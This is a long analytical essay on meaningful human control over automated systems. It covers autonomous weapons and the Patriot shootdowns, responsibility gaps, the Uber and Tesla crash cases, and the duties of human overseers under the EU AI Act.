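Sharkey ranks five levels of human control over weapons. At the best level, a person with full awareness deliberates about a specific target. At the second, the computer suggests several targets and the person chooses, which could be acceptable if they have time to consider each one. At the third, the person approves or rejects the computer's proposal, which Sharkey considers unacceptable because of automation bias. Sharkey also rejects the fourth level, where the person has only a limited time to veto an attack, and the fifth, where the weapon is fully autonomous.

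Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Missy Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. Sharkey attributes this to quick, automatic thinking, in which people accept suggestions, ignore missing evidence and suppress doubt. For example, someone who sees a man fire a rifle may assume he is an enemy without looking around and seeing the wolf that is attacking the man's goats.

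The psychology behind Sharkey's ranking is plausible, but the ranking is too rigid. Whether approval works depends on how much time and independent evidence the person has. A commander with an hour and a second source of intelligence may judge a single proposal better than a hurried commander judges a list. Sharkey himself notes that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list.

### The Patriot shootdowns

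During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its software classifies each track, and either the crew or the computer launches the interceptor, depending on the mode.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the crew fired in self-defence.

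The crew could check little else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft or hold their fire.

It also criticised the classification rules, which were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. Other contributing factors included the rules of engagement and the planning of routes for returning aircraft.

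On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the order was only to make the launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic firing mode and launched. If so, the people responsible misunderstood what their own system would do as well as what it had detected, a lethal case of mode confusion.

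In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot shootdowns on poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor shared awareness across the air defence network, and largely automatic operation that had taught crews to trust the software. The Board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, in view of some 60 Patriot units, which meant millions of possible sightings and many chances for a mistake. If there were two million sightings and the system fatally misjudged one in a million, two shootdowns would be expected. The Board wanted operators to be more involved, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

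Sharkey, who dates the shootdowns to 2004, attributes them to the short time allowed for a veto. That may be true of the F/A-18, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, so their mistake is evidence about approval. They had the authority, the means and a little time, and they were attentive, much like the pilots of Air France 447. But they had no independent way to find out that the label on their screen was wrong.

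### Can a machine tell who is a lawful target?

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who doubts that machines can be aware of a situation, argued in a 2016 paper for the Geneva debate that they therefore can't meet a condition the law sets for any attack. The law allows attacks only on lawful targets, and to identify one, the attacker has to understand the situation, including who people are to each other and what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been one. Engineers can automate recognition only when they can specify in advance what the machine will encounter, and they can't do that for war because unforeseen situations keep arising.

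Suchman later distinguished between accuracy in hitting a chosen point and accuracy in identifying the people there. Better guidance improves only the first, so a missile can land within a metre of the point its operator chose and still hit the wrong people.

The step about advance specification is weaker than it was in 2016, because software trained on data can interpret scenes that no programmer described or wrote rules for. But such software can also learn the wrong rule. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, gives the example of a system trained to recognise soldiers with rifles that instead learns to recognise people holding long, thin objects. Such a system might attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. The commander has no obvious way to discover this error from a list of the system's successes.

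Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually distinguish targets better than soldiers do. Machines don't panic or seek revenge, they can combine many sensors, and they don't need to shoot first in self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and an unmanned battery might have been able to wait. Russia similarly told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. But Arkin's argument is about what machines could achieve, and a system that doesn't panic can still misidentify an umbrella.

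The two sides may be arguing about different targets. A warship on the open sea is recognisable and remains a military object. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, which are military by their nature. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus looks the same whoever is aboard, so recognising it doesn't establish whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which their use wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

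### Deciding earlier

A commander could also exercise control before the weapon selects a target. In May 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether this was possible (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The commander would limit what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. For example, a commander who restricts a drone to attacking launchers in one valley before noon doesn't know which launcher it will hit, but knows that it will hit a launcher in that valley before noon.

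These limits work by keeping the commander's knowledge from going out of date. Suppose that the commander has just checked the valley and found no civilian vehicles. If such vehicles arrive independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one has entered after t hours is:

Chance = 1 − e^(−r × t)

If one vehicle arrives every two hours on average, r is 0.5. The chance of at least one arrival is 8% after ten minutes and 63% after two hours. If the commander restricts the drone to a quarter of the valley and arrivals fall in proportion, the two-hour figure drops to 22%. Limiting the type of target also helps, because a drone that attacks only launchers, unlike one that attacks any truck, should ignore most of the vehicles that arrive.

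Setting limits on the weapon is a reasonable substitute for watching every strike if the commander's estimates are sound. The commander needs to know how often civilians use the valley and how often the software mistakes a bus for a launcher. Limits therefore make the commander rely less on situation awareness and more on a mental model of the weapon and the area. They also fail if the weapon can change them during the mission.

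### Control spread across many people

A single commander rarely has all this knowledge. Analysts supply the traffic estimates, engineers test the software, lawyers review it and an operator launches the drone. Roff and Moyes accept that different people may act at different points, and they extend human control to cover design before a war and accountability after it.

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist in Denmark, and her colleagues develop this view from the history of air defence. In 2021, she and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had quietly lowered expectations of operators, who often had seconds to approve what a system proposed. Bode and Watts ask that operators understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and that they be able to question its choices. Bode's later work describes decisions about force as distributed between people and machines,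 from development to use. In the Patriot cases, the people who wrote the broad classification rules had shaped the crew's decision years earlier.

This describes how such weapons work more accurately than one person pressing a button does, and it shows where else to intervene. But knowledge held by different people gives them control only if it reaches whoever can stop the attack. For example, the neighbouring battery's data links didn't help the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado.

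Networked weapons are even harder for a commander to understand beforehand. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, considers weapons that draw on whichever sensors are available. One sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system attack it, and these roles can change from moment to moment. It may be impossible to predict which machines will make up the weapon, so a commander can't study them all in advance.

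A good interface can bring together some of the scattered information. A 2022 study by Ioana Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the interface as necessary but not sufficient for human control. A screen can show the weapon's status, what it has detected and how to stop it, but it can't make an unpredictable system predictable, and operators still need training to interpret what they see. The mixed results of transparency trials with unmanned vehicles also suggest that a good interface is not enough.

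### What governments have agreed in Geneva

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that government experts had worked on for more than two years, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Those responsible for a weapon had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, through limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks. States also had to provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and reduce automation bias. The draft did not mention awareness or explicitly require anyone to know what was in the target area at the moment of a strike.

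The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found several safeguards missing, including a requirement that weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel had objected that some of these terms were unclear. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

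A ban on using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit was also removed from the draft. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, and doesn't make a weapon's legality depend on foreseeing its effects. The United States considered the ban redundant. Austria was baffled, since the ban had been in the draft for a long time and no one had complained. Israel is right that the law doesn't demand perfect foresight, but an assessment of expected harm is of little use if the user can't predict roughly what the weapon will do.

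Hankyoreh 21 says the deletions also included limits on the number of attacks and a ban on changing a mission's parameters without human approval. It is less clear whether the ban was deleted. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters at a meeting hours before the adoption.

Much of the final argument concerned word order. The draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained the year before that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, and control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. In the new wording, "human" may no longer apply to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged negotiators to attach it to both words. According to another United Nations transcript,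 Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

The adopted text contains a requirement about knowledge. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the text to a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is closer to a mental model of the weapon than to awareness of the particular place where it is used. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

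On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other big arms producers weakened the agreement, which does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. Most states favoured a binding treaty, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

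## Who is responsible when the overseer could not have known?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 chose to fire, but they had almost no way to discover that the aircraft's label on their screen was wrong. It would be harsh to blame them much, and it isn't obvious who should take the blame instead.

Since Aristotle, philosophers have set two conditions on moral responsibility. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been in a position to know. Ignorance excuses people only when it isn't their own fault, so an operator who ignored the training isn't excused for not knowing about the stop button.

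Suppose the ferry crosses in fog, hits the drifting sailing boat and kills a man on board. The video shows only grey, and the screen labels the boat "mooring buoy, 98% certain". The operator has a stop button but no reason to press it. The engineers who trained the software have never seen it make this mistake and have no control over the crossing. If nobody else meets the conditions of knowledge and control either, the man's death falls into a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

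### How the gap arises

Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. Machines that learn or choose their own actions can cause harm that nobody controlled and nobody could have foreseen.
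3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.
5. Where someone must be responsible, as in war, it is wrong to use such machines.

Matthias was mainly concerned with learning. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave and describes this in a manual. If someone gets hurt, the manufacturer is to blame if the operator followed the manual, and the operator is to blame if they ignored it. This arrangement stops working when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour then depends on experiences that the manufacturer didn't choose and the operator can't inspect.

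Sparrow asked who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target, using it was the army's decision. The commander ordered the mission but didn't determine which target the weapon selected. The weapon did that itself, but Sparrow thought it made no sense to punish a machine that can't suffer. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

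### Who denies the gap, and how

Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that there is no responsibility gap, because responsibility takes more forms than those who argue for a gap recognize. After an accident, people can blame someone, but they can also demand an explanation or insist on changes, and they could even direct some of these responses at the machine. Much of what people do after accidents fits this description. But even if the ferry company explained the collision and retrained its software, the dead man's family might still reasonably ask whether anyone had done wrong.

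In 2022 Peter Königs challenged believers in the responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and, if it does, why it should worry anyone. Many harms are nobody's fault. If lightning strikes a boat, for example, insurance can still compensate the owner. The comparison is weaker when an autonomous ferry causes the harm, because the company that owns it could have spent more on radar.

A more practical reply is that designers and deployers can foresee the harm well enough. They can predict that the software will mislabel some boats, though not which ones or when. With the upgraded software, the ferry has 0.6 collisions per 10,000 crossings. A company that runs 10,000 crossings a year should expect a collision about every twenty months, so it can't call one unforeseeable. It may still have a good defence for taking the risk, such as that human helmsmen would have hit more boats.

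This removes many of the supposed gaps in responsibility, since the overall behavior of learning systems is often fairly predictable even when their individual actions are not. A gap could remain if the software failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

Other philosophers trace responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this to pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision avoidance. Before flying, a pilot should check that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, or have someone check for them. If the pilot skips this check and later can't prevent a collision, they are responsible because of that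 omission. Designers have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. In the ferry's case, someone decided to let it sail in fog, when the operator could no longer check the labels by eye.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that responsibility gaps can occur and ask how designers can prevent them. They took "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and based their definition on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, a person controls an action if it results from a way of making decisions that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces who recognises a good reason to go outside and help a neighbour, but can't act on it, isn't responsible for staying in.

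Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one mind to a system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so the software learned to look for snow and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

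The ferry's software would have the same fault if it recognised buoys by how little they move. It would be right on most days because most things that stay still in the harbour are buoys or moored boats, and only a becalmed boat would expose the error.

The second condition, tracing, applies to the people who design or use the system. At least one of them must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, but there is a gap because no single person meets both requirements.

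Awareness matters to both conditions. Tracing mostly requires a good mental model, which a person can acquire long before the system runs. Tracking requires situation awareness whenever the design relies on a person to notice what the machine misses. In the fog, the operator can't see the boat and the software has mislabelled it, so the boat's presence, which should have stopped the ferry, has no effect on it.

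Giving an operator a stop button may therefore not be enough. The fog-bound operator might accept responsibility for the crossing without ever having learned that the software confuses still boats with buoys, while the engineers know this but assume the operator will catch the errors. The ferry would then fail both conditions, even though someone is watching it.

Now suppose the company removes the operator but has a safety manager who has studied the software's mistakes. She allows the ferry to sail only in clear daylight, along a channel closed to small boats, and accepts that she will have to answer for any collision. This ferry could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly propose separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't interact safely with cyclists.

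Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly guilty.

### Whose reasons?

Some critics say the theory is too abstract to apply. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) cites several, including Merel Ekelhof, who objects to concepts that ignore the conditions in which people have to use them. Tracking in particular does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them.

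Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make the theory more practical by deriving four properties that designers can aim for:

- People have set explicit moral limits on where and how the system may operate, and it stays within them.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations, which is close to what human factors researchers call shared awareness.
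- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect what the AI does to people who know that they are responsible.

The third property would protect the operator in the fog, who had full authority to stop the ferry but could barely tell when to do so.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one a person acts on, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. Suppose a driver who is late for work wants their car to speed past a school. If the car obeys, it tracks the driver's motivating reasons, but the children's safety is a normative reason to slow down. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires tracking normative reasons. This seems right, because otherwise a car that did whatever its driver wanted would count as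 being under meaningful control.

His refinement creates a new difficulty, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Some moral theories hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. On these theories, the safety of the man in the sailing boat is equally a reason for the operator, the engineers and the company. If the ferry responds to that reason, its response doesn't show whose reason it is tracking, so tracking can't identify who is responsible.

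Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles give them particular reasons. A supervisor has a duty to her students that a stranger doesn't have, and an AI agent that works for her can track that duty. They acknowledge that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking to test whether the system behaves as it should. His solution is simpler and works better for the ferry, where several people have much the same reason to avoid a collision but differ in what they understood.

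### Answering without blame

Baum and colleagues also challenge the idea that responsibility always requires foresight. They distinguish being blameworthy from being answerable, which means owing an explanation to the people affected. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles her email and declines meetings. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week most of the refused requests come from students who want supervision.

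The students can demand an answer from her. She might justify the refusals by showing that the agent ranked the requests correctly. If it didn't, she might have an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she couldn't reasonably have noticed. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. Baum and colleagues argue that she owes an answer even if she set up the agent faultlessly and the harm was unforeseeable. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with offences for which the law requires no intention or negligence.

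Their account conflicts with that of the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Similarly, the ferry company could have taken precautions against collisions, even if it couldn't have foreseen this one.

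It seems reasonable for the company to owe the dead man's family an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. The account is less convincing for people near the bottom of an organisation, because it holds that a person's role determines what they must answer for, and an employer can write almost anything into an operator's job description. Baum and colleagues allow that both the person who deploys an agent and the company that supplies it may be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open who should answer first and who should pay compensation, which may matter more to the people involved.

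### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that a human overseer with limited control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails and thereby protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Elish also discusses the pilots of Air France 447. In both cases, she argues, public accounts focused more on the mistakes of the people at the controls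 than on the system that had made those mistakes likely.

A responsibility gap, where too little responsibility is assigned to anyone, can lead to a crumple zone, where one person is given too much. If nobody clearly deserves the blame but the public or a court wants someone to take it, the overseer is an easy choice, because their name is on the shift rota and there is often a recording of what they did.

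An overseer who gets the blame may deserve some of it. To judge how much, an investigator has to ask what a reasonably careful person could have done in the same position, and who was responsible for the conditions the overseer worked under.

### The crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented test. On the evening of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any marked crossing. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 miles an hour, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next in its 2019 report:

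| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds before | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds before | The label became "bicycle" |
| 1.5 seconds before | The label went back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds before | The label became "bicycle" again. The software recognised that she was in its path and began a one-second pause |
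| 0.2 seconds before | The pause ended, the car began to slow down, and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

The car detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

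Uber's software raised many false alarms, so the company deliberately included the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car was designed to slow down gently, sound an alarm and leave any further action to the driver. A rough calculation suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at around 15 miles an hour instead of 39 if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger.

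The Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show while looking at work messages on another device. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

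It also criticised Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending two employees in each car, which left one person to watch the road. A camera recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber had no safety manager for the programme and had done too little to protect drivers from complacency.

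Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal punishment. Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The crash left no responsibility gap. Vasquez could have stopped the car and knew that watching the road was her job. Even if she couldn't have reacted in the final second, her responsibility traces back to her decision to look away. Uber controlled the design and the staffing, and could have known from decades of research what happens to people who monitor automation alone.

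The car failed the tracking condition of meaningful control because it didn't respond to a person crossing the road outside a crossing. Whether the arrangement met the tracing condition is less clear, since managers were in a position to understand the risks even if they didn't. The company relied on the driver to make up for the software's limits, but the driver trusted the software enough to look away. This is close to the division between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about.

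Whether Vasquez was in a moral crumple zone depends on how strictly one reads Elish. Vasquez had more control than the idea suggests, and she misused it. But of the causes the Safety Board had identified, the criminal courts dealt only with her own conduct.

### A jury divides the fault

In August 2025, a civil jury in Florida reached a different kind of result in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle. The vehicle's owner, Dillon Angulo, and his girlfriend, Naibel Benavides Leon, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

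Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. He was distracted and also had a faulty mental model of the car.

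The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the division of fault may not be final.

The outcomes in Arizona and Florida differ partly because one case was criminal and the other civil. A prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage on weaker proof. Dividing fault suits accidents with several causes, but it does little to help a driver whom prosecutors have already charged. Legislators can also decide some of these questions in advance by giving drivers immunity.

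### Whom do people blame?

Jurors bring their own intuitions to such cases. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers, one of which could be a machine, shared control of it. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But if both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

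This supports Elish's worry, but only for accidents in which the human also does something wrong. These may be the most common kind, because an overseer who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes can nearly always be accused of missing one. Awad and colleagues concluded that leaving safety standards to juries could put too little pressure on manufacturers. The Florida jury did assign most of the fault to the driver, consistent with the experiments, but the damages against Tesla were hardly lenient. Jurors who spend weeks hearing evidence about a product's design may also judge differently from people who read a short description.

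A second study is more troubling because it concerns crashes that drivers of partly automated cars couldn't reasonably avoid. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites this 2022 paper by Niek Beckers and colleagues, in which participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to prevent.

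### Do drivers meet the tracing condition?

In a partly automated car, the driver is usually the person meant to satisfy the tracing condition. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished version of Tesla's system for city streets. Before drivers used the Beta, Tesla emailed them a warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them they were responsible for staying alert.

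So these drivers had been told about their responsibility, but it is less certain that they understood the system. Many had grown complacent with Autopilot or expected it to keep them safe when they were distracted or impaired. Some used it on roads it wasn't designed for, which Nordhoff and colleagues attribute partly to misunderstanding or inexperience. Others hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would falsely detect their hands on it.

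These lapses call for different judgements. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel knows they are defeating a safety check, so any crash that follows traces back to their choice. A driver who doesn't know which roads Autopilot can handle may fail the tracing condition, in which case some of the responsibility falls on whoever sold them the system without making its limits clear.

Drivers were also more careful with the less reliable product. Seventy-three said Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said the Beta increased it because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous. The interviewees were mostly enthusiastic men from online Tesla communities, and Tesla had given early access to drivers with high safety scores. They probably knew more about the system than the average owner, but may also have been more inclined to trust it.

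Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used the same interviews to compare how safe drivers felt with whether the car had done what they wanted. They searched the transcripts for remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. The car had failed to do what the driver wanted in every remark about feeling unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe. Some of these 13 remarks came from drivers who felt safe because they were ready to take over, and others from drivers who assumed that the car knew better, and only the first group were keeping control. The analysis concerns drivers' wishes, which are motivating reasons, so it can't show whether the car responded to the reasons that Veluwenkamp thinks matter.

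George and colleagues tested drivers' sense of responsibility more directly. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a car that steered itself past slower traffic at 50 kilometres an hour. The drivers had a steering wheel but no pedals. In each of eight automated drives, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver. In half of the drives, the driver and the car steered together, both applying force to the wheel. In the other half, the driver could take control by pushing the wheel hard enough.

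Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering, which fits the idea that staying active keeps people ready. They rated their own responsibility fairly high in both versions, and the ratings didn't differ significantly. The instructions had said that the system might cause collisions and that the driver must intervene, which seems to have been enough to make people accept responsibility. George and colleagues find that worrying, because drivers accepted responsibility even where the system's limitations might have prevented them from fulfilling it.

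It also suggests a weakness in the tracing condition. A company can get drivers to accept responsibility with a few sentences in an email, but giving them an accurate understanding of the car takes much more work. Even their sense of responsibility may not last through a long drive, since some participants said they felt less responsible on quiet, straight roads or when the car could finish a manoeuvre without them.

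Drivers' sense of control was a poor indicator of their actual control. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but those who reacted more slowly felt more in control. They suggest that a late, forceful correction may feel more like control than an early, gentle one. If this holds up, drivers may feel most in control when they come closest to hitting the motorcyclist. The evidence is only tentative, because the study had 24 participants, mostly from one university.

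## What do laws ask of human overseers, and can people do it?

Tesla told drivers in an email that they were responsible for its unfinished software, but didn't check that they understood it. A law can also make people responsible for overseeing a system without ensuring that they understand it. To avoid this, the European Union's AI Act lists what the overseer of a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that keeps certain products safe.

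These rules probably wouldn't cover the ferry's steering software, because the Act leaves ships' equipment and cars largely to separate legislation. But the ferry company may well have a high-risk system in its office. Suppose it uses software that scores applicants for deckhand jobs from 0 to 100, and a recruiter checks the scores before deciding whom to interview. The software has learned to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, so it gives 31 to a good sailor who spent two years caring for her father.

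### Five duties and four conditions

The Act divides oversight between two companies. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of this rule, lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the ferry company, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using such a system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's safety or rights, it must inform the regulator and suspend use. Neither article gives the recruiter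 a personal duty to catch anything.

Whether the recruiter can help the sailor depends on abilities that a law can't create by listing them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have self-control, and intend to do the job properly. Here are the five duties in Article 14 with the conditions they depend on, mostly as Sterz and colleagues match them:

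| The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it handles unusual careers badly, and notice when it does | Knowledge |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score makes any application look worse | Knowledge and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that 31 measures likeness to past recruits, not skill at sea | Knowledge |
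| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the sailor anyway | Power and self-control |
| Stop it safely | Switch off the scoring and read the applications | Power and self-control |

The law is best at securing an overseer's power to intervene. An inspector can press the stop button, reverse a score and read the recruiter's job description to check whether overrides need a manager's permission. The company can still weaken that power in practice. A recruiter who has to file a report after every override may leave a doubtful score alone for fear of being unable to justify the change.

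The two articles only partly secure the recruiter's knowledge. The provider's instructions and the deployer's training can give the recruiter a decent understanding of the software, including that it handles career breaks badly. But the recruiter also has to notice the problem in this application, perhaps after reading two hundred others, and neither article can guarantee that. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the five duties cover the system's output but never mention its input. A recruiter could interpret the 31 correctly and still not know that the software had read "full-time carer" as "unemployed".

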